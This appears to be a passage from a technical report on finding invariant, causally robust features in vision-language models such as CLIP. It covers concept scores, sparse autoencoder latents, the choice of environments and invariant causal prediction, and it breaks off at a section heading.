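# Selecting robust causal features in vision-language models by testing for invariance

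## What an invariant feature is and why invariance may point to a cause

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that handles images and text together, for example to match a photograph to a description or answer a question about it. The model represents an image internally as a long list of numbers. A feature is any measurable part of that representation, such as a single number, a direction in the space of numbers, or a score for a concept like "grass". Some features predict the right answer wherever the photograph comes from, while spurious features predict it only under the conditions that produced the training data. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing data from several conditions and keeping the invariant features, whose relation to the answer stays the same. The idea comes from causal statistics, where, under certain assumptions, the direct causes of an outcome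 keep their relation to it when other parts of the system change.

The usual example is a cow classifier. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the tags that an image-recognition system gave to photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the system returned "Cow" and "Grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, it returned water, beach and seashore, but not cow.

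Accuracy on the training conditions does not reveal this failure. Suppose that every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal's outline and a rule based on the colour of the ground then classify every photograph the same way, and more photographs from the same places will not show which rule is right. Where the two cues agree only most of the time, the wrong one can be more accurate. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built such a case from a standard set of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of the other and 10% of the test set. A network that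 minimised its error on the pooled training data reached 87.4% accuracy there and 17.1% on the test set. The same kind of network, given only greyscale images, reached 73.0% on the test set.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Much of the work on invariant features in vision-language models starts from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one network for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings in the same space. For each batch of N pairs, training adjusts the encoders so that the cosine similarity between embeddings is high for the N true pairs and low for the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,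 so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

To classify a photograph, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a cow." The text encoder turns the sentence for class c into a vector t_c, the image encoder turns the photograph x into a vector z, and the model computes

P(c | x) = exp(s · cos(z, t_c)) / Σ_k exp(s · cos(z, t_k)),

where the sum runs over all the classes and s is a scale, set by the so-called temperature, that the model learned in training. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. As Radford and colleagues note, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Once both vectors have length 1, the score of a class is simply the sum of the products z_j · t_cj over all coordinates j. The rule treats a coordinate that carries the animal's outline exactly like one that carries the grass. If cow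 captions mostly accompanied pictures of pastures, the vector for "cow" may well point partly towards grass.

A generative vision-language model passes the representation of the image to a language model, which writes an answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Radford and colleagues first tried a generative model that wrote captions. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted the caption's words without their order. Switching that baseline to matching whole captions with images made it another four times more efficient. For feature selection, generative models differ from CLIP mostly in practical ways. CLIP produces one vector per image and one score per class, while a generative model has candidate features at many layers and word positions. The experimenter must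 also choose which output to measure before testing a generative model, such as the probability that the answer begins with "cow".

Changing conditions can still be a problem for CLIP despite its broad training. In *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on embeddings from CLIP's unmodified image encoder, using wildlife photographs from all locations but one. Average accuracy at the omitted location was 60.2%, compared with 83.0% for classifiers trained on that location. The gap shows that the relation between embeddings and labels differs between locations. The background may be responsible, but so may differences in the mix of species or the quality of the images.

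### Environments and the invariance condition

An environment is a set of data collected or constructed under one condition, with a distribution that differs from that of other sets. The condition can be a camera location, a country, a drawing style or a hospital. In the cow example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand in green pastures and 90% in another. This small difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies between environments. Shuffling all the photographs together, a common practice in machine learning, destroys this information.

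Write Y for the output, which for now is the true label, E for the environment and X_S for a selected set of features. The invariance condition is

Y ⟂ E | X_S,

which reads "Y is independent of E given X_S". Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, state it as an equality: for any two environments e and f and any value x, the distribution of Y given X_S = x is the same in e as in f. Someone who already knows the selected features learns nothing more about the label from hearing where the photograph was taken.

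In the coloured digits example, shape satisfies the condition because the label matches it with probability 0.75 in all three environments. Colour violates the condition because the label matches it with probability 0.8 and 0.9 in the training environments and 0.1 in the test environment. Shape and colour together also violate it. When both point to the same class, the probability of that class, by Bayes' rule, is about 0.92 and 0.96 in the training environments and 0.25 in the test environment. Adding a spurious feature to an invariant set can therefore raise training accuracy while making the set no longer invariant.

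The condition leaves a great deal free to vary. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, split the joint distribution in environment e into three factors:

p_e(x_S) · p(y | x_S) · p_e(other features | x_S, y).

Only the middle factor lacks the subscript e. In the hospital example, patients' ages and clinical routines may differ between hospitals, as long as patients with the same selected measurements have the same chances of each outcome in every hospital. The condition also doesn't guarantee that the selected features are useful. If the class frequencies are the same in every environment, the empty set of features satisfies the condition but predicts nothing beyond those frequencies.

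### Why direct causes satisfy the condition

So far the condition is purely statistical. Its link to causes runs through the structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes, or parents, and a random noise term. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences gives the causal graph. For the coloured digits, with D the class that the shape indicates and C the colour, the equations are:

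- Y := D, flipped with probability 0.25
- C := Y, flipped with probability p_e

The graph is D → Y → C. An intervention replaces one or more equations. It may fix a variable at a chosen value, written do(C = red), or only change the variable's distribution. The three environments of the digit experiment come from interventions on the equation for C, which set p_e to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The equation for Y is the same in all three.

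Given its direct causes, a variable Y has the same distribution in every environment if the mechanism that produces it does not change. Let Y = f(X_PA, ε), where X_PA are the parents (direct causes) of Y and ε is noise that is independent of them. Assume that f and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment. If the parents are fixed at some value x, then Y = f(x, ε), and the distribution of ε is unaffected because ε is independent of the parents. The distribution of Y given x is therefore the same in every environment, even if the frequency of x or the other variables change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear models, provided that no intervention acts on Y itself.

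The argument works only if the set includes every direct cause of Y. If one is missing, a change in it can shift Y while the selected features stay the same. An indirect cause can't reliably replace a direct one, because an intervention can alter a step between the indirect cause and Y.

Sometimes even the true cause meets only a weaker condition. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with a cause X₁, an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on both variables gives nearly all the weight to the effect, with coefficients of 0.91 for X₂ and 0.09 for X₁ in the first environment, and 0.95 and 0.05 in the second. The mean of Y given X₁ is the same function of X₁ in both environments,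 but the full distribution is not, because the noise in Y changes. A test that requires the full distribution to be the same would reject the cause, so Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the best predictor, here the conditional mean, be the same.

The reasoning so far goes from causes to invariance, but selecting causal features requires inferring causes from invariance, which is a weaker inference. If all environments are identical, every set of features passes an invariance test, causal or not. For text classifiers, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) requires that the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relation that matters for the task stays fixed. In *CAFE*, Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) list hidden common causes, biased selection of the data and a change in the mechanism as conditions that break the invariance of causes themselves.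 Two families of methods still rely on the inference from invariance to causes. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests sets of predictors and keeps the predictors common to all accepted sets, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a representation for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Features that pass in the training environments may still fail in new ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM prefers an invariant predictor that generalises worse.

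### Stable values, stable relations and stable effects

Authors use the word "invariant" for at least three properties of a feature, and a feature can have one without the others.

A feature has a *stable value* if it stays the same when someone edits the input in a way that should not matter. For example, an experimenter can darken a photograph and compare the feature before and after. This test is easy to run because it needs no labels, but a feature for grass may pass it as easily as a feature for horns, and a feature that is always zero will always pass. A related requirement, that a feature have the same distribution in every environment, can reject good features. In the regression example, the variance of the cause X₁ doubles between environments, so a method that matches distributions would discard X₁.

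A feature X_S has a *stable relation* to the label Y if Y is independent of the environment E given X_S, written Y ⟂ E | X_S. The feature itself may still be common in one environment and rare in another. In this report, "invariant feature" means a feature with a stable relation to the label, unless stated otherwise.

A feature has a *stable effect* if intervening on it changes the output in the same way in every environment. The simplest intervention inside a model is an ablation, in which the experimenter sets the feature to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and records how the output changes. In CLIP, setting coordinate j to zero lowers the score for "cow" by z_j · t_cow,j, apart from the effect of rescaling the vector to length 1. The factor t_cow,j comes from the text encoder and does not depend on where the photograph was taken. A given value of a grass coordinate can therefore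 raise the "cow" score by the same amount in Switzerland and in the Sahara, although grass is much weaker evidence of a cow in one place than in the other.

### Causes of the label and causes of the prediction

The grass coordinate consistently affects the model's prediction, but deleting it doesn't change the animal in the field. A feature can therefore cause the model's prediction without causing the true label.

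Song and colleagues draw one graph of how images arise and another of how a classifier predicts labels. In the first, the label influences two kinds of factors, which together produce the image. The environment alters one kind and leaves the other unchanged. For the label "bird", the shapes of wing and beak are stable, while feather colour looks different by day and by night. The second graph runs from the image through the same factors to a predicted label, so feather colour is a cause of the prediction whenever the classifier gives it weight. Song and colleagues deduce from the two graphs that the mechanism from the stable factors to the prediction is the same in every environment, whereas the mechanism from the whole image to the prediction is not. Because they assume the graphs, the result applies to CLIP only as far as the contents of real photographs divide into these two kinds of factors.

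Evidence that a feature is robust has to involve the true label, because a test that uses the model's prediction instead can be worthless. A trained model is a fixed function, so once its entire embedding is given, its prediction is the same in every environment. If Y is the prediction and X_S is the whole embedding, the condition Y ⟂ E | X_S therefore holds automatically, however heavily the model relies on grass. Ablation separately tests whether the model uses the feature.

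### Causal and anticausal prediction

When the target is the true label, it still matters whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call a task causal if it predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal if it predicts a cause from its effect. Handwriting is their example of an anticausal task. A person intends to write a 7 and moves their hand to produce the image, so the label causes the pixels. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes anticausal problems as more common among classifiers. For the coloured digits, however, the digit's shape causes the artificial label, because Arjovsky and colleagues computed the label from the shape.

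A photograph can be a cause or an effect of its label, depending on what the label records. An annotator's tag is an effect of the photograph, while the species of the animal is a cause of what the photograph shows. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue about this question. One speaker argues that the image causes the label because human annotators look at the pixels to choose it. The other answers with an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy of the same patient, not from the image. For robustness, the species is usually the variable of interest, and the task is then anticausal.

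The causal direction affects which relation can be expected to stay stable. In a causal task, the mechanism is P(Y | X), which stays the same when the frequencies of the inputs change. In an anticausal task, the mechanism is P(X | Y), which describes, for example, how a cow produces an image of a cow. P(Y | X) then depends on both this mechanism and the class frequencies, by Bayes' rule. For example, a feature might respond to the outline of 90% of cows and, by mistake, of 10% of camels in every environment. Where cows and camels are equally common, an animal that triggers the feature is a cow with probability 0.9. Where only one animal in ten is a cow, the probability drops to 0.5. The feature therefore violates Y ⟂ E | X_S, even though it detects cows just as reliably in both environments.

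For image features, the condition therefore requires the extra assumption that the classes are equally frequent in all environments or that the analyst has reweighted the data to make them so. Song and colleagues' graph includes this assumption, since it has no arrow from the environment to the label. The alternative is to compare the features within each class, using the condition X_S ⟂ E | Y. The outline satisfies this condition whatever the proportion of cows.

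The anticausal direction also changes what "causal feature" can mean in this literature. The theorem of Peters and colleagues concerns the parents, or direct causes, of Y, but the features of a photograph do not cause the animal's species. A feature such as the outline of a cow passes the test because it is an effect of the label that arises in the same way in every environment. Most "causal features" of images are causal only in that sense.

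## Choosing the candidate features and the environments

Before testing for invariance, the analyst chooses which parts of the model to treat as candidate features and which sets of data to treat as environments. The test cannot select a cue that no candidate feature represents, or reject a spurious cue whose relation to the label is the same in all the chosen environments.

### Coordinates, subspaces and attention heads

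The coordinates of the embedding are the easiest candidates to obtain, because they require no additional training. CLIP ViT-L/14 produces 768 of them per image. They are hard to interpret, however, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. CLIP's training objective also gives the individual coordinates no special role. If R is a rotation, then cos(Rz, Rt) = cos(z, t) for every image vector z and text vector t, so rotating the outputs of both encoders in the same way changes the coordinates but none of the predictions. A cue for grass may be spread over hundreds of coordinates that also encode parts of the animal, and testing one coordinate at a time can easily miss it.

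A linear subspace does not depend on the choice of axes. Let the columns of a matrix U be r directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. For an embedding z, the feature is the list of r numbers Uᵀz, and UUᵀz is the part of z that lies in the subspace. A good candidate is hard to find because there are infinitely many subspaces. A method has to compute one from data, and the analyst has to choose r. If r is too large, the subspace includes spurious directions along with useful ones. A subspace also has no name, so the analyst can only look at images with large projections and guess what they have in common.

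Attention heads are larger units inside the image encoder. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, several attention heads move information between tokens, and each head adds its output to the tokens. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each. An experimenter can ablate all 384 heads one by one, but if a head carries information about both the animal and its surroundings, ablating it can't remove one without the other.

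### Named concept scores

A concept score starts from a phrase instead of a part of the network. The analyst writes a list of concepts, such as "legs", "beak" or "an animal on a tree branch", and CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. The score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the image's embedding, which is also how CLIP scores a class. Within one dataset, the scores for a concept may range only from about 0.1 to 0.3, so *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) rescales them to run from 0 to 1. An analyst comparing environments has to apply the same rescaling to all of them, because rescaling each one separately could create or hide a change in the score's relation to the label.

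Concept scores need no training beyond CLIP's own, and each has a name. But the name can mislead, because the vector for "beak" may point partly towards branches. Bénard and colleagues discuss this problem, known as information leakage, in concept bottleneck models, which predict the label from concept scores alone. Long concept lists make it worse, because correlated concepts can compensate for one another. One concept bottleneck model used about 50 concepts per class on a standard ten-class image dataset, compared with the recommended five or so. A concept list also omits whatever its writer did not think of, such as a timestamp in the corner of a photograph.

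### Sparse autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to write a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the Top-k version, which *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) sets out, an activation vector a with N numbers becomes a code h with F > N numbers:

h = TopK(W_enc · a + b_enc)

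â = W_dec · h + b_dec

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry h_j is a latent, and column j of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction â. Training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + α · ‖e − ê‖², with e = a − â.

The second term trains dead latents, which no longer activate on any input, to reconstruct the error e left by the active latents. Their reconstruction is ê, and α sets the term's weight.

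*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets inputs use different numbers of latents instead of exactly k each. It keeps the n · k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection so that an image's code does not depend on the other images in its batch.

An SAE takes much more work than a list of concepts because it has to be trained on many activations, and part of its dictionary may end up unused. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a dictionary of 34 million latents in which 64.7% were dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that training with an extra loss term left almost no dead latents by the end, counting a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens.

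The reconstruction is also incomplete. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on three CLIP image encoders, and the SAEs left 10% to 18% of the variance of the patch tokens unexplained. If a cue lies in that remainder, no test on the latents will find it.

SAE latents are appealing because people can often interpret them, either by looking at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly or by asking a language model to describe them. But interpretable features are not necessarily robust. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a language model's activations and tested them on eight datasets with altered text. Classifiers that used selected SAE latents often did worse on the altered text than ordinary logistic regression on the full activations. On three tasks where the latents did badly, the researchers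 had another language model rank eight latents by relevance to the task, placing those that looked spurious lower. On two of the three tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent slightly improved the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, by 0.024 and 0.052.

### Sparse CLIP: building readable coordinates into the model

Instead of training an SAE afterwards, one can train CLIP so that its own coordinates are sparse. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting negative coordinates of the image and text embeddings to zero and enlarging the embedding from 768 to 55,296 coordinates. Removing negative values takes away most of the freedom to rotate the embedding, since a rotation would generally make some coordinates negative again. In small trials, the larger embedding raised accuracy only when the coordinates could not be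 negative, and non-negative coordinates without the enlargement lowered it.

Qin and colleagues then trained a ViT-L/14 model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. On average, an input activated about 365 coordinates, or 0.66% of the total. Across ImageNet and five related test sets, the sparse model classified 75.6% of images correctly, compared with 75.1% for a dense model. It was worse at matching whole captions to images, ranking the right image first for 43.7% of captions, compared with 45.5% for the dense model.

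Qin and colleagues measured a feature's readability by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, according to the original CLIP. The average similarity was 0.549 for Sparse CLIP and about 0.52 for two published SAEs, compared with a baseline of 0.485 for the whole dataset. A high score is little evidence of robustness, because a feature that responds only to grass would score well. Most features responded to both images and text, so they could name a feature after the words that activate it most. One feature they called "British" responds to currency, buildings and food. Cues that share a feature like this may behave quite differently when the environment changes.

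Sparse CLIP has to be trained from scratch, so its features do not explain existing CLIP models. The larger final layer adds 14% to the parameters of the image encoder, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or the extra parameters. Features also change during training. One responded to goatees early on, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. A list of selected coordinates therefore applies to only one saved version of the model.

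### How much of the image a latent depends on

A latent labelled "dog" may respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. Ro and colleagues call this difference the latent's information scope and measure it with the Contextual Dependency Score (CDS). The score comes from a paired edit. They enlarge a photograph to be one patch wider and taller than the encoder's grid, then cut out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. With a 14 by 14 grid, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the position of those patches and the strip of image around them.

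For each latent, Ro and colleagues took the five images that activated it most strongly. They recorded where in the shared patches the latent was active in each crop and scaled each of the two maps to sum to 1. They then computed the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the maps, which is the smallest average distance that activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. The score averages this distance over the five images:

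CDS_j = (1/5) · Σ_m EMD(M_j,1^(m), M_j,2^(m)) / D,

where M_j,1^(m) and M_j,2^(m) are the two maps for image m and D is the length of the diagonal of the shared grid. A low score means that the latent stays on the same content after the shift.

Most latents had low scores, but the histograms had separate peaks at higher values, so Ro and colleagues divided the latents at a threshold. In the smallest encoder, CLIP-B/16, 7,247 of 24,576 latents fell into the high group. These latents were active mainly on outlier tokens, a few tokens with unusually large norms that earlier researchers associated with information about the whole image. Attention heads showed the same contrast between ordinary and outlier tokens. In one head of CLIP-L/14 known to attend to meaningful objects, the one-patch shift moved attention by an average of 0.8 patches on ordinary tokens and 4.4 on outlier tokens.

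Ro and colleagues next subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained simple linear models on what remained:

| Encoder | Removed latents | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.8 | 25.9 |
| | high CDS | 75.5 | 26.0 |
| | low CDS | 64.9 | 11.7 |
| CLIP-L/14 | none | 80.8 | 26.7 |
| | high CDS | 81.3 | 26.4 |
| | low CDS | 78.3 | 13.9 |
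| CLIP-L/14-336px | none | 80.7 | 24.9 |
| | high CDS | 82.1 | 24.0 |
| | low CDS | 82.9 | 15.5 |

Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, got much worse in all three encoders when Ro and colleagues removed the low-scoring latents. Classification results were mixed, and the third encoder, which takes larger images, improved whichever group they removed. The two groups differ in size, so some of the damage from removing the low-scoring latents may reflect their number.

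The CDS tests only whether a latent's value stays stable under one edit, so background latents can also score low. Ro and colleagues suggest that CLIP-L/14-336px has learned local latents for background regions. The scaling step also hides changes in strength, so a latent that stays in the same place but fires half as strongly scores zero. An analyst can use the CDS to help describe the candidates, but a low score is no reason to call a latent causal.

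### Different training runs learn different latents

A dictionary also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched latents across the two SAEs with an algorithm that maximises the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

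Only 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE, which penalises large codes instead of keeping the top k values, was more stable.

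A latent that appears in only one dictionary can still be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

The number of activations used to train an SAE also affects which latents it learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary is reproducible.

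All these figures come from language models, and vision models may behave differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites a study in which the most active latents for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, were stable across five SAEs. In Li's own experiments on two vision encoders, ablating a latent and ablating its partner had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting.

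If a method selects 100 latents from one dictionary, and they are typical of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, another run will contain close counterparts for only 30 to 42 of them. A latent's index identifies it only within its own dictionary, so a useful report also gives the latent's direction and the images that activate it. Repeating the whole selection with several seeds shows which choices recur.

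The selected latents may also be more reproducible as a group than individually. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the subspace that unstable latents span in one run closely approximates the corresponding subspace in others. For example, if two latents at right angles in one run appear in another run rotated by 60 degrees within their plane, each has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its counterpart and counts as unmatched, even though both pairs span the same plane. This favours selecting the subspace when the goal is a robust classifier rather than a readable list of latents.

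### Recorded domains

With the candidates in place, the analyst needs environments. The simplest source is data that people collected under different conditions and labelled accordingly. Several image collections are standard:

| Dataset | Contents | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest; the usual benchmark has 4 locations and 10 classes | Background, lighting, camera angle and mix of species |
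| PACS | 9,991 images in 7 classes: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches | Style, including colour and texture |
| DomainNet | About 587,000 images in 345 classes: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings | Style and amount of detail |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 training images of waterbirds and landbirds, cut out and pasted onto other photographs | Land or water in the background |
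| MetaShift | 12,868 sets of everyday photographs covering 410 classes | Surroundings, such as the objects that appear next to a cat |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs that researchers gathered by following ImageNet's original procedure | Small differences in collection |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes | Colour and texture |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 classes | Style and material |
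| ImageNet-A | Photographs in 200 classes that an earlier classifier got wrong | Difficulty, for many different reasons |
| ObjectNet | Household objects that paid crowd workers photographed on request | Background, rotation and viewpoint |

A domain label rarely isolates one cause of variation. Two wildlife cameras, for example, differ in both vegetation and mix of species. In PACS and DomainNet, a change of style removes colour or texture from every class, which helps to find features that respond to shape.

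The ImageNet variants mostly serve as test sets, and they do not all test the same thing. Qin and colleagues' sparse model was 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the dense one on ImageNet-A but 1.3 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2. Averaging over the variants hides this difference. ImageNet-A's images are also a biased selection, because they were chosen based on one classifier's mistakes.

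Waterbirds shows how a natural choice of environments can reverse the result of a test. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, and 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds on water. If land is one environment and water the other, a feature that records the background completely determines the environment E. The label Y is then automatically independent of E given that feature, so the spurious feature passes the test.

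A good detector of the bird's shape fails the invariance test because waterbirds are rare on land backgrounds and common on water backgrounds. If it responds to 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, a bird that triggers it has a 0.13 probability of being a waterbird on land and 0.98 on water. Comparing features within each class corrects both results. The analyst can also mix both backgrounds into every environment, in proportions that differ between environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with their coloured digits, and keep the classes equally frequent.

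### Paired edits

An experimenter who can edit inputs can create variation instead of relying on what occurs naturally. A paired edit changes something that should not matter, such as the lighting of a photograph or the wording of a sentence, and keeps the label. The shifted crops that Ro and colleagues used are one example. Kantamneni and colleagues made some of their altered test sets by changing the language of the text or the spelling of names. CLIP-ICM, the method of Song and colleagues, estimates an invariant subspace of CLIP's embedding from paired edits.

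Pairs of original and edited images require far fewer examples than separate collections. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across images, and an edit shifts it by 0.1 on average. With two unrelated sets of photographs, an analyst needs about 1,800 images in each for that shift to equal three standard errors. If the shift varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1, nine pairs are enough, because the differences between animals cancel within each pair.

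An edit can change more than intended. Image-editing software that replaces a pasture with a beach may also alter the edge of the cow or the shadow beneath it, and a feature may respond to those changes. Even the carefully matched crops of Ro and colleagues change both a patch's surroundings and its position in the grid, so we cannot tell from the score which of the two a latent depends on. Edits also cover only the cues someone thought to edit, and they test only whether a feature's value stays stable, so they do not replace a test that uses labels.

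### Environments inferred from unlabelled data

Many datasets have class labels but no record of where each example came from, so some methods try to infer the environments. One approach is to train an ordinary classifier, assume that it has learned the spurious cue, and split the data so that the relation between the classifier's prediction and the label differs as much as possible between the parts.

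This works well on the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues. The ordinary classifier learns mostly colour. An ideal split puts the digits whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first environment and is always wrong in the second. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, because the errors in colour are independent of the errors in shape. The test therefore rejects colour and keeps shape.

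If the colours had agreed with the label only 60% of the time, the ordinary classifier would have learned shape instead. The same procedure would then split the digits by whether shape agrees with the label. Shape would be perfect in one environment and useless in the other, while colour would stay at 60% in both, so the test would keep colour. In the pooled data, the two cases differ only in which cue is stronger. The method therefore needs outside knowledge, in this case that a classifier learns the spurious cue first. Inferred environments are best used to suggest which features may be spurious, which an analyst can then check against recorded conditions or edits.

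### When a spurious feature does not vary

The most serious failure is keeping a non-causal feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. This can happen with any source of environments. Suppose that half the animals in every environment are cows, and that 85% of the cows and 15% of the other animals stand on grass. An animal on grass is then a cow with probability 0.85 in every environment, so the grass feature satisfies Y ⟂ E | X_S. It also passes the comparison within each class. Adding more photographs only confirms that the relation is the same, and so does adding environments if they all vary something else. For example, paintings and photographs differ greatly in style, but both may show cows in pastures, and a test across the two would then keep the grass feature.

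Small variation between environments can go undetected in practice. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% agreement at three standard errors takes about 225 examples per environment, and a difference between 80% and 82% takes about 6,900. The number of cues also matters because, in theory, IRM needs more training environments when the spurious part of the representation has more dimensions.

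No statistical test can reveal a cue that never varied, but an analyst can look for likely ones in advance. A concept score for "grass", for example, shows whether the share of cows on grass differs between environments. If it doesn't, the analyst can edit the backgrounds or add data from elsewhere. A short checklist covers the main points:

- What varies? For each suspected cue, measure how its link to the label changes between environments. A difference in style or location alone is not enough.
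- What stays fixed? List the cues that have the same link to the label everywhere. The test cannot judge them. For paired edits, check that the edit left the object itself intact.
- How many examples does each cell hold? A cell is one class in one environment, divided further by the spurious cue where that is known. With the 56 waterbirds on land, an estimated response rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With the 3,498 landbirds on land, the margin is 1 point.
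- Do the label proportions shift? If they do, reweight the classes or compare features within each class.

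## Testing whether a feature's relation to the output is stable

Once the analyst has candidate features and environments, they can test the invariance condition Y ⟂ E | X_S on data. The output Y is the true label unless stated otherwise. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), developed by Peters and colleagues, tests whole sets of features and limits how often the set it selects contains a feature that is not a cause.

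### Invariant causal prediction step by step

ICP starts from a table in which each row holds the features, the label and the environment of one example. The features may come from an image encoder or, in other uses, from relations elicited from a language model. The analyst chooses a significance level α, usually 0.05, and proceeds as follows:

1. List every subset S of the candidate features, including the empty set.
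2. For each subset, fit a model that predicts Y from X_S.
3. Test whether the relation between X_S and Y is the same in all environments. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the relation really were the same. Reject the subset if the p-value is below α.
4. Keep the subsets that the test did not reject.
5. Return the features that all the kept subsets have in common. If the test rejected every subset, return no features.

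Write S* for the set of direct causes of Y and Ŝ for the answer. Peters and colleagues prove that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof uses the fact that S* is invariant, so a valid test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. If S* is kept, the intersection of the kept subsets contains nothing outside S*. This argument relies only on the test of S*, so α needs no correction for the number of subsets, and wrongly keeping other subsets can only make the intersection smaller.

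In simulations with 100 kinds of linear system, ICP included a false cause in at most about 5% of runs, in line with its guarantee, while the error rates of all the competing methods reached 40% or more. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of causes. It did best in 23 of the 100 settings, while a competing method did best in 54.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The candidate features include the direct causes of Y, and no hidden variable influences both these causes and Y.
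- The environment affects Y only through the features. It does not change the mechanism that produces Y.
- The environment is not itself an effect of Y.
- The test is valid for S*, which usually means that the fitted model has the right form.

The third assumption rules out some tempting choices of environment, so ICP's guarantee doesn't cover them. Waterbirds assigns each background according to the bird's label, so splitting by background means splitting by an effect of Y. Environments inferred from a classifier's mistakes also depend on the label by construction.

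If the environment acts directly on Y, the harm is usually limited. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) show in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* that no subset of features is then invariant unless effects cancel exactly, so a sufficiently powerful test rejects every subset and ICP returns no features.

### The cow and the background

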